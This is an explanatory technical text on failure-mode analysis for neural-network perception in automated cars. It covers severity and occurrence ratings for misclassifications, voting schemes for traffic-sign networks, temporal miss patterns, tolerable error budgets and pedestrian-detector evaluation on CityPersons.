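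The team uses the confusion matrix to list the failure modes systematically. To find the effect of each one, the team needs the car's driving policy, the rules that determine how the car reacts to each kind of object. The team then compares how the car reacts to the reported class with how it would have reacted to the true class. The difference can increase the risk of a crash or delay the car, as when it stops unnecessarily, and C-FMEA assesses both effects.

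The classification may also be uncertain. A classifier normally gives a probability for every class, and there are too many possible combinations of probabilities to list in a table, so C-FMEA uses abstract classes instead. In Czarnecki's example, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" belong to a foreground class, and foreground and background together make up "any". A network that can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist reports "foreground", which is vague but correct. Czarnecki calls this under-classification rather than misclassification.

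The pairs in the next table come from Czarnecki's slides. The actions and ratings are illustrative and assume a cautious policy.

| True object | Reported class | Car's action | Added crash risk | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian or cyclist | Slows and leaves room for either | Low | Low |
| Pedestrian | Any (pedestrian or road) | Slows until the view is clearer | Low | Medium |
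| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Expects the person to ride on along the lane | Medium | Low |
| Pedestrian | Road | Drives on | High | None |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Waits for a figure that never moves | Low | High |

Under this policy, a vague output is safer than a confident wrong one. If the car instead ignored every object it could not fully identify, the output "any" would be as dangerous as "road". A severity rating therefore depends on both the network and the driving policy, and the team has to review it when either changes.

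The choice of classes also determines which errors the analysis can find. In Czarnecki's example, everything other than pedestrians and cyclists counts as background, so classifying a cow as background is correct, even though the car may drive into it. Adding a class for animals would make that classification a failure mode.

Czarnecki outlines the case study in the same order as the method. The study describes the class hierarchy, the perception module and the driving policy, then assesses how each deviation from the policy affects safety and progress, and finally applies the results to the confusion matrix.

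A single rating for each pair is still coarse, because the harm also depends on the scene. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from TU Dortmund, argues that engineers must consider the rest of the processing chain and the car's situation to tell whether a misclassified or missing object leads to hazardous behaviour. A team can split the row by situation, but this makes the table longer and leaves fewer test images for each entry.

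### How likely each confusion is

The counts in a confusion matrix give a first estimate of likelihood if the test images resemble the scenes the car will encounter. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) examines what influences such counts. Czarnecki's slides list seven influences. Several are close to causes that Burton names, such as unclear definitions and gaps in the data. The list also includes sensor properties and difficult scenes, such as those with partly hidden people.

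Labels matter particularly for pedestrians and cyclists. If people disagree about whether a person wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, some of the "errors" between the two classes are disagreements among labellers. Czarnecki notes that a reliable label may need as many as six independent votes.

Czarnecki's slides illustrate uncertainty about what a model has learned with stickers that caused a network to misread signs as speed signs. An attacker can choose the most harmful misclassification and cause it on purpose, so its frequency in ordinary images does not predict how often it will occur. An FMEA needs a separate row for deliberately caused misclassifications, with a likelihood based on how easy the attack is.

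### Traffic signs and weighted votes

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) rated the severity of confusions numerically and used the ratings to combine several networks. Their worksheet lists eight failure modes of a sign recognition system, including a late result, a blocked camera and a misread sign, but they rated only ordinary misreadings. They left out the detection rating because the system works on live images, and defined risk as probability times severity.

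Each confusion has a severity level of 0 (no safety risk), 1 (minor effects) or 2 (a possible serious accident). These are some of the ratings for German signs:

| True sign | Reported sign | Severity level |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 60 | Speed limit 120 | 2 |
| Speed limit 120 | Speed limit 60 | 2 |
| Stop | Speed limit 60 | 2 |
| Speed limit 60 | Danger | 1 |
| Stop | Danger | 0 |

Gao and colleagues give the same level to reading a speed limit of 60 as 120, which may make a car drive far too fast, and to reading 120 as 60, which may make it an obstacle in fast traffic. They give a 0 to reading a stop sign as a danger sign, which is hard to defend because the car could enter a junction without stopping. The ratings also differ between the study's two sign collections. Reading "stop" as "go right" gets a 0 in the German set, but reading "stop" as "front or right" gets a 1 in the other.

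Gao and colleagues assigned 0, 1 and 10 points to the three levels. The risk score *R* adds up the points for every confusion, weighted by its share of the test images:

*R* = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ × *S*ᵢⱼ

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of all images that show sign *i* and the network reads as sign *j*, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the number of points assigned to that confusion. The best of the three networks, EfficientNetB0, made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 images. Its risk score is (17 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 6,315, or about 0.031. A network could misread every stop sign as a danger sign without raising its score, because that confusion is assigned no points.

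The other two networks were VGG16 and AlexNet, and all three were trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Gao and colleagues split its 12,630 test images in half and used one half to set each network's weight and the other to measure the results. Each weight is inversely proportional to the network's risk score, which gave 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

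In a hard vote, each network gives its full weight to the sign it rates most probable. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so its choice always wins, whatever the other two networks predict. In a soft vote, each network divides its weight among the signs in proportion to its probabilities. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives a 55% probability to a limit of 120 and 45% to a limit of 60, while VGG16 gives 90% to 60 and AlexNet gives 80% to 60. A hard vote would select 120, but a soft vote would select 60, which receives 0.573 × 0.45 + 0.301 × 0.90 + 0.126 × 0.80 = 0.63 of the total weight.

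The table shows the main results and the severe errors found when the experiment was repeated on a new random split of the same test images.

| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Severe errors in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 16 |
| Simple majority | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 16 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 15 |
| Soft vote, FMEA weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
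| Soft vote, weights from GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 14 |

The FMEA weights gave the fewest severe errors, but their advantage over the best single network shrank from six images to two in the repeat. Weights from the language model GPT-4o gave the highest accuracy in this table but nearly twice as many minor errors as the FMEA weights, so the methods rank differently by accuracy than by risk. The simple majority vote was at a disadvantage because Gao and colleagues used the answer of AlexNet, the least accurate network, when all three networks disagreed.

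The weights are uncertain because severe errors are rare. Applying the same formula to the errors on the evaluation half gives EfficientNetB0 a weight of about 0.48 instead of 0.573, so it would no longer win every hard vote.

Gao and colleagues also altered the images with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in many small steps to push the network towards a wrong answer. Under the milder version of the attack, severe errors rose from 16 to 118 for EfficientNetB0 and from 33 to 539 for AlexNet. An FMEA that took its likelihoods from the clean images would have underestimated the frequency of these errors by a factor of about 7 for EfficientNetB0 and 16 for AlexNet.

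The soft vote with FMEA weights made 48 severe errors under this attack, though its accuracy fell to about 62%. Gao and colleagues compare it with AlexNet alone, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with their best network would. Even the comparison with EfficientNetB0, which made 118 severe errors, is doubtful. On clean images, the weighted hard vote in the repeat matched EfficientNetB0 in accuracy and both error counts, as expected if that network decides every vote. Under attack, however, the hard vote made only 62 severe errors, which suggests that the single network and the voting system were tested on different altered images. If so, the drop from 118 to 48 does not measure the benefit of voting.

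### Averages and the choice of costs

The risk score is an average, so many minor errors can count as much as a few disastrous ones. Suppose one system misreads 10% of signs, with a severity of 1 per error, and another misreads 0.1%, with a severity of 100. Both have an average severity of 0.1 per sign. Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish such systems by their conditional value-at-risk, the average severity over a chosen share of the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of readings, the average severity is 1 for the first system and 10 for the second. Liu and colleagues derive severity from the action that each reading would lead to, much as C-FMEA does, and account for readings improving as the car approaches the sign.

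Engineers can also assign a loss to each kind of misclassification and have the software report the class with the lowest expected loss instead of the most probable class. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) discusses such rules for networks that assign a class to each pixel of a street scene, and the difficulty of setting the losses.

Suppose a missed pedestrian carries a penalty of 100 points and a phantom a penalty of 1, and the network gives a patch of the image a 3% chance of being a pedestrian and a 97% chance of being road. Reporting "road" has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 100 = 3, and reporting "pedestrian" has an expected penalty of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. Software that minimizes the expected penalty therefore reports a pedestrian. With these penalties it does so whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, which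 could make the car brake for many patches of empty road. A ratio of 10 to 1 would raise the threshold to about 9%. Setting the ratio means deciding how many unnecessary reactions are acceptable to avoid one missed pedestrian, which can't be determined from a confusion matrix.

### Rating a whole limitation

The number of possible confusions grows quickly with the number of classes, and the 43 German signs alone allow 43 × 42 = 1,806. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate five broad limitations instead of individual confusions. The five, taken from Sämann and colleagues, are poor generalisation, slow response, opacity, implausible outputs and poor robustness.

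They rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, as in ISO 26262, and add a security analysis that rates possible attacks by impact and feasibility. Controllability ranges from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Two of the five rows are paraphrased below, without their severity and exposure classes.

| Column | Slow response | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
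| Hazard | The car brakes or steers too late because it receives the perception results late | Engineers can't properly check or debug the network, so some ways it fails stay hidden while the car drives |
| Controllability | C3, because the driver can't take over in time | C3, because the driver does not know that anything is wrong |
| Safety goal | Deliver results within the time that safe driving requires | Make perception failures traceable and monitor them |

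The error in the slow-response row is a late output. A team can measure the delay, calculate how far the car travels in that time and judge the likely injury. Because the opacity row does not specify an error, the hidden failure could be a missed pedestrian, a phantom or a harmless wrong label, each with a different severity. The driver's ignorance is also not specific to opacity, since a driver may be equally unaware of a miss by a network that engineers fully understand. Pavlitska and colleagues themselves describe opacity as not directly hazardous, which agrees with Burton's view of it as a factor that weakens other measures.

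The rating for poor generalisation has a similar problem, even though its row does name an error. Pavlitska and colleagues base the rating on undetected objects in unfamiliar conditions, which can lead to a fatal collision. The same weakness can produce phantoms or make the network confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian. A single rating covers only the worst known error, so a limitation's severity can be rated meaningfully only through the individual errors it causes.

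The controllability ratings depend on whether a driver can take over. A car at automation level 3 can ask a driver to do so, while a level 4 car has to reach a safe state without one. Pavlitska and colleagues cover both levels. They rate implausible outputs such as false obstacles C2 because a driver may regain control, but rate attacks on the network C3 because a car at level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. By that reasoning, the C2 rating does not hold for a level 4 car, so the two levels need separate rows.

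Pavlitska and colleagues say that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Their stated aim is to find the areas that most need investigation, and they single out robustness and generalisation. Broad categories are adequate for that, but an engineer choosing a safeguard for a particular detector needs to examine individual errors.

### Parts with no integrity level

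ISO 26262 can also make a perception error look less serious than it is. Its ratings lead to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or to "quality management" (QM), which means the part needs no special safety process under that standard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that developers often take QM to mean a part is irrelevant to safety, and then skip the analysis that ISO 21448 requires.

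For severity classes S1 to S3, exposure classes E1 to E4 and controllability classes C1 to C3, the rating in the ASIL table depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total gives QM. A hazard in S3, the class for injuries that people may not survive, is therefore rated QM if it is also in E2 and C1, because the total is 6.

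Abbaspour and colleagues use hands-off driving as their example, a function that steers on motorways while the driver remains responsible. A perception module checks that the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The software then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

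Abbaspour and colleagues' ISO 26262 analysis of the function switching on by mistake gives severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2. The total is again 6, so the result is QM, and they explain that the driver is responsible for using the function only on suitable roads. Their ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability, but that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both are above zero. They also question whether the driver is a reliable safeguard, since drivers may not know which road conditions the function needs.

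The example shows that a QM rating does not end the analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, so the example does not show that the function is too dangerous. They then derive illustrative requirements, including at most one false classification of the road in ten hours of driving, or one per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. They also mention a possible limit of one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. A module that only just met the first requirement would meet this limit only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications led to such an event. To show this, the team would need evidence of how often drivers notice the mistake in time.

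The severity rating in an FMEA must therefore be based on the possible injury, not the part's integrity level. A low ASIL or a QM rating may reflect rare exposure or confidence that the driver can avoid the collision, neither of which makes the injury less serious. If failing to detect a pedestrian could cause a death, the row should keep its high severity even in a driver-assistance system, and the driver's chance of preventing the collision should be recorded separately.

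## Errors over successive frames and tolerable error rates

A camera detector may process ten or more frames (images) per second. If it misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the car loses a tenth of a second of braking and can compensate by braking slightly harder. If it misses the same pedestrian for three seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres and may have no room left to stop. The occurrence rating for missed pedestrians therefore has to reflect how often long runs of misses happen, which is hard to judge from the single-frame miss rate.

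Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in five successive frames with probability 0.1⁵, or in one five-frame sequence in 100,000. Suppose a second detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in every frame where that pedestrian appears, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses the others independently in about 9.1% of frames. Its overall miss rate is also 10%, but about one sequence in 100 consists entirely of misses, a thousand times as many as for the first detector. A test that reports only the share of missed frames gives both detectors the same result.

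### From vehicle behaviour back to detector errors

The causal chain in ISO 21448 does not describe how errors develop over time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) extended it in *STEAM & MoSAFE* with the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). An error sequence in STEAM is the series of errors that one component makes over time, and it is hazardous if it leads to hazardous vehicle behaviour. There are too many possible sequences to list, so engineers group them into error sequence patterns, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames".

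MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a method for finding hazardous patterns of errors over successive frames. Engineers start from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle and calculate how long it must last to cause a crash. They then work back through the software one component at a time, determining which errors in each component's input would produce the harmful output.

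Czarnecki and Kuwajima's case study is an automated speed control. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and should stop 5 metres short of it. At every moment, the driving policy calculates the braking it needs from the speed *v* and the distance *d*:

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 5))

At the start, the car needs to brake gently, at 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s², and it stops after 15 seconds. The hazardous behaviour is an unintended interruption of braking, during which the car acts as if the road were clear and accelerates at up to 1 m/s². Afterwards it has to brake harder, and it crashes if the deceleration it needs exceeds its maximum of 8 m/s².

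| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The table assumes the worst possible timing. With these values, an interruption of 1.97 seconds causes contact only if it begins when the car has already slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the other vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also rely on a theorem that one interruption can always do more harm than several with the same total length, so engineers only need to analyse single interruptions. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single one of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

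The severity classes apply to belted people in the front seats of the approaching car. They can't be used for pedestrians, because an impact at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) could seriously injure someone on foot.

The tracker is software that links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object for a few frames after the detector loses it. Whenever the tracker reports no vehicle, the car stops braking. The modeled tracker can bridge gaps left by the detector but never adds misses of its own, so a crash requires at least as many missed frames as time steps without braking. Real trackers can fail in other ways, such as by losing an object's history, as happened in the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona. In the model, with steps of 0.1 seconds, fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames of the approach cannot cause a crash. The paper gives the corresponding limit for the most severe crashes as 36 in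 one place and 35 in another; 3.57 seconds is 35.7 steps, which lies between the two.

This rule is cautious because it ignores the order of the misses. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently would reach 19 misses in about one approach in six, but nearly all of those misses would be isolated, and the tracker would bridge them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima found patterns of consecutive errors useful in other scenarios, and using one here would distinguish harmless scattered misses from a dangerous run.

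An error that lasts for the whole approach can also be harmless if it is small enough. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, which corresponds to underestimating its speed by about 7%, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the policy keeps correcting as the gap closes. Even if the car brakes 50% less than it should, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre reserve.

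Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the model with a complete automated driving program in a simulator. After they adjusted the model to this program, it predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe, or 16 if the tracker had already found the vehicle, because the tracker can bridge 9 missed frames. They then removed between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. The car never crashed with 23 misses, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The model's limits were lower mainly because it assumes full acceleration during an interruption.

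The car normally stops within 56 frames in this scenario, so the proposed requirement limits the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 consecutive frames. The threshold of 24 has less support than the model's prediction of 16. A hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to about 3%.

### Combining the backward and forward routes

FMEA works forwards from an error to its effects. For a missed pedestrian, the effect is usually "possible collision", whether the detector misses one frame or fifty. Working backwards from a collision to the errors that could cause it lets the team define the error more precisely, for example as "24 or more misses in 56 frames while approaching a stationary vehicle", and rate longer runs of misses as more severe.

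The backward analysis finds only errors that can cause the behaviour it starts from. A team that starts with interrupted braking will not find the phantoms that cause hard braking, though a forward analysis of the error classes would include them. The backward analysis also stops at the neural network, because engineers can't calculate which images would make it miss an object for 24 frames. If one large network does most of the driving, there may be no components with readable outputs to trace the error back through.

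For the network itself, Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend dividing the expected scenes by conditions such as weather and vehicle type and measuring how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each group. They argue that this can show the risk is acceptable without identifying the triggering conditions, a step ISO 21448 requires. This is reasonable for estimating risk, but a team that finds the rate too high still has to know what causes the misses, and FMEA has columns for recording those causes.

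The results also have to fit into the safety case for the whole vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, criticise an earlier template that includes a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument connecting the two. Their own template makes the connection separately for each driving situation:

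crash rate = rate of the situation × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

In one of their situations, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The pattern covers the sequences of frames in which the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming car and the turn becomes dangerous. The team also has to show that the pattern includes every sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in that situation.

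In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 10 km, and its makers allow one crash per 10 million km from missed detections in this situation. If they assume that every hazardous run of misses ends in a crash, such a run may occur in at most one in a million approaches. The template then divides this allowance among conditions that affect perception but not how the vehicles move.

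### A failure budget for a sign detector

Engineers can also derive a tolerable miss rate from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert. Pai treats a false confirmation of a sign and a failure to confirm a real one as mutually exclusive events. The system can miss a sign while fully operational, whereas an earlier analysis had equated a missing alert with the loss of the alert function.

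Pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so the assessment rates the malfunction as minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. The detector's share of this budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000. The detector examines 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each miss has an independent probability *p*, the probability of failure is:

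P(failure) = Σ C(12, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over *m* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the budget when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A detector that misses one image in ten could therefore meet a target of one failure in 5,000 approaches.

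The calculation assumes that the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. They come from one continuous video, and the network always gives the same output for the same input. Pai argues that the formula is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic image sequences.

Without that verification, the limit per image offers little protection. Suppose that, for one sign in 1,000, a detector misses the sign in every image, and that it misses the other signs in 5% of images. Its overall miss rate is about 5.1%, well within the limit of 10%, but it fails to confirm about one sign in 1,000, five times the budget. The team therefore has to test complete approaches as well. Showing a failure rate below one in 5,000 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Pai's sample size of 26,393 independent images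 is for estimating the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points.

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, so it gives no limit for false positives, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The omission affects the choice of threshold. Pai considers thresholds of 5 to 7 detections, over which the tolerable miss rate falls from about 18% to 9%. A threshold of 5 tolerates the most misses, but the software would also confirm a phantom after only 5 false detections. A detector that can brake a car without a pilot's involvement would need a limit for each type of error, and probably a stricter one for misses.

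### Tolerable misses by distance

In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive limits on perception errors for cars on motorways. They start from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ events per hour, or about one in 1.5 million hours, based on the US accident rate. In their model, the risk from each kind of error is the product of four factors: how often the error occurs, how likely it is to occur in a scene where it matters, how likely it is that nobody can prevent the collision, and how likely the collision is to cause the harm in question.

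For the second factor, they took recorded pairs of vehicles travelling one behind the other and simulated what would happen if the rear vehicle failed to detect the front one for a certain time. The rear vehicle otherwise followed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance. The share of pairs that collided gave the probability for each distance band. These are some of the resulting limits for misses that last one second:

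| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | About one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25 to 50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 75 to 100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 hours |
| 175 to 200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

The permitted error rate is about 300 times higher in the farthest distance band than in the nearest. Dangerous scenes were most common between 25 and 50 metres, but the nearest band has the lowest permitted rate because Yu and colleagues required the rate to rise with distance.

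The absolute values depend on several choices. Yu and colleagues also cite a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for German motorways, and using it would make every limit about 4.5 times stricter. They assign the entire risk to missed objects because they assume that planning and the actuators contribute almost nothing. They leave out phantoms because a car that follows RSS would respond to them with little risk of collision, even though their example of a hazard is sudden braking with another vehicle close behind.

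The analysis treats position errors separately. For a car travelling at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h, the tolerable error in distance is 17 metres. This limit keeps the difference in speed at impact to 50 km/h or less, the highest severity accepted in the analysis, but does not prevent a collision.

Their final check does not show that a real system meets the limits. They report that a tracking program missed objects at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that it satisfies the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ for the band from 25 to 50 metres. But the measured number is more than 20 times the limit, even before it is converted from a rate per frame to a rate per hour. At ten frames per second, it would mean about five missed frames an hour. The check does not measure how often consecutive missed frames add up to a one-second miss.

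### The same failure at different speeds and places

The consequences of a perception failure also depend on where it happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is on an open stretch of road or at an intersection, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The paper uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state.

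In one experiment, the car has a 10⁻³ probability of overlooking a hazard each time it needs to brake. When it overlooks a hazard, it detects it a little later, possibly too late to avoid an accident. After 9,100 hours of driving, the probability is about 0.1% for a serious accident and about 0.12% for a minor one. Reducing the probability of overlooking a hazard to 10⁻⁴ lowers both accident probabilities by a factor of about ten.

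Popov and colleagues then allowed the failure in only one kind of state at a time. At high speed, the same failure probability did more harm on open roads than at intersections, while at low speed the reverse was true. They conclude that developers should improve perception first for fast driving on open roads, then for fast driving at intersections, then for slow driving at intersections, and last for slow driving on open roads.

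Part of the difference probably comes from how often the car has to brake in each place. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking on open roads but only 2 within intersections, so the estimate for that change at intersections is very uncertain. The order of priorities applies only to collisions between cars. The model counts every accident below 15 m/s as minor, but a pedestrian can die in a collision at that speed, so including pedestrians could move slow driving at intersections much higher on the list.

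Popov and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the assumption that planning contributes almost nothing to the risk. With perfect perception and a driving policy that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours was 1.2%. This figure can't be compared directly with the perception result because one input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time. But a team that gives its whole risk budget to perception would need evidence that its driving policy is far more reliable than the one in this example.

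### Occurrence ratings for a network

For a neural network, an occurrence rating can describe how often hazardous error sequences arise under stated driving conditions. The team weights each condition by how often the car encounters it, as with the day and night miss rates earlier. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Pedestrian encounters per 100,000 km | Share with a hazardous run of misses | Hazardous runs per 100,000 km |
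|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Dry night | 480 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Rainy night | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.20 |

The total is about 0.26 hazardous runs per 100,000 km, or one in 390,000 km. Rainy nights account for 0.2% of the encounters but more than three quarters of the hazardous runs. If the car did not drive on rainy nights, the rate would fall to about one in 1.7 million km with the same network. The rating therefore applies to a network in a specific operational design domain, and the team has to revise it when either changes.

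The team also has to establish the shares, and the smallest are the hardest. If it has tested 30,000 independent daytime encounters without a hazardous run, it can claim a rate below one in 10,000, but not below one in a million. The upper limit for daytime driving is then 0.95 runs per 100,000 km, more than the estimates for all three conditions combined. An occurrence rating based on what the team can demonstrate would be much worse than one based on its best estimate, and the FMEA should record which one it uses.

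## Why detectors miss pedestrians: evidence from experiments

A detector's high miss rate on rainy nights may be due to dim light, reflections, umbrellas or a lack of similar training images. These factors occur together, and each calls for a different remedy. To determine which belongs in the cause column of the FMEA, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others the same.

In an example from Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a detector no longer found the pedestrian directly in front of the car after random black and white pixels were added to a street image. Nothing else had changed, so the noise caused the miss, but one image can't show how often this happens. Larger studies mostly compare different pedestrians in unaltered images, so they show where misses are common but don't establish why.

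### Sorting pedestrians by distance and occlusion

Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of boxes drawn around people in the Cityscapes street images. The standard score covers only the "reasonable" subset, meaning people whose boxes are at least 50 pixels high and who are at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show that this rule can leave out a person standing right in front of the car while including many small figures far away.

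Their alternative uses the segmentation labels that Cityscapes provides for the same images. These labels give the class of every pixel, such as person, car or road, and also distinguish one person's pixels from another's. A program can therefore calculate how much of a box the pedestrian fills and what covers the rest. It sorts the boxes as follows:

- If the pedestrian's own pixels fill less than 60% of the box, the pedestrian may be partly hidden.
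- If cars, plants, signs and similar objects fill more than 70% of such a box, the program records environmental occlusion. Any part of the box beyond the edge of the image counts towards this share.
- If other people make up most of the person pixels in the box, it records crowd occlusion.
- If both kinds of occlusion apply under looser thresholds, it records ambiguous occlusion.
- Everyone else is clearly visible, and belongs to the foreground if the box is at least 190 pixels high and to the background if it is smaller.

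Suppose a pedestrian's bounding box has 25,000 pixels, of which 8,000 show the pedestrian and 9,000 show another person standing in front. The pedestrian fills 32% of the box and makes up 8,000 / 17,000, or 47%, of the pixels that show people, so this is crowd occlusion.

The printed formulas do not quite produce these groups. The inequality for crowd occlusion is reversed, so it selects people who account for more than half of the person pixels in their box. The rule for ambiguous cases would also include every case of environmental occlusion and leave that group empty, yet Feifel and colleagues count 364 pedestrians in it. Their program must differ from the formulas, so the published code is the better starting point for a team that wants to reuse the categories.

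The 190-pixel limit corresponds to a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 22 metres. A simple calculation gives this as the distance the car needs to stop from 30 km/h: 12 metres for braking on a slippery road, 4 metres for processing the image, 2 metres as a reserve and 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car.

The validation images contain 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians, so a combined score mostly reflects detection of background pedestrians, whom the car still has time to avoid. "Clearly visible" refers only to how much of the person is covered, so it can include someone in a dark coat against a dark wall. The categories therefore can't show how clothing or contrast affects detection.

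For each group *P*, the filtered miss rate at a confidence threshold *c* is:

MR(*P*, *c*) = missed pedestrians in *P* / all pedestrians in *P*

Feifel and colleagues calculate the miss rate at nine thresholds, at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, and take the geometric mean. In a variant of this score, only ghost detections, which are phantoms with no real pedestrian close by, count as false positives. Duplicate or badly placed boxes then no longer count toward the false-positive limit, so the detector can run at a lower threshold and misses fewer people.

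### Results for 44 detectors

Feifel and colleagues compared four backbones. A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features such as edges and shapes from the image. They trained 11 detectors with each backbone, each starting from different random values. The table gives the mean scores in percent.

| Backbone | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Background | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
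|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 1.6 |

Feifel and colleagues found miss rates 2.2 to 2.8 times as high for pedestrians in the background as for those in the foreground. Distant people cover fewer pixels, which probably explains much of the difference, but they may also stand in more cluttered surroundings. A possible design-time measure for small figures is to use a camera and network with higher resolution. The results show that misses correlate with distance, but not how many misses higher resolution would prevent, because Feifel and colleagues did not vary it.

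The backbone measurably affected the scores. HRNet had the lowest mean score in every column, and its advantage over CSP-ResNet-50 in the foreground is larger than their confidence intervals. But results on the standard benchmark poorly predict results elsewhere. For example, MDLA came second on the "reasonable" subset but last in the foreground when only ghosts counted. HRNet's lead over FPN-ResNet-50 in that column could be due to chance.

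All these scores are probably somewhat too good, because Feifel and colleagues used the same images to choose the best checkpoint (a version of the network saved during training) and to compute the final scores.

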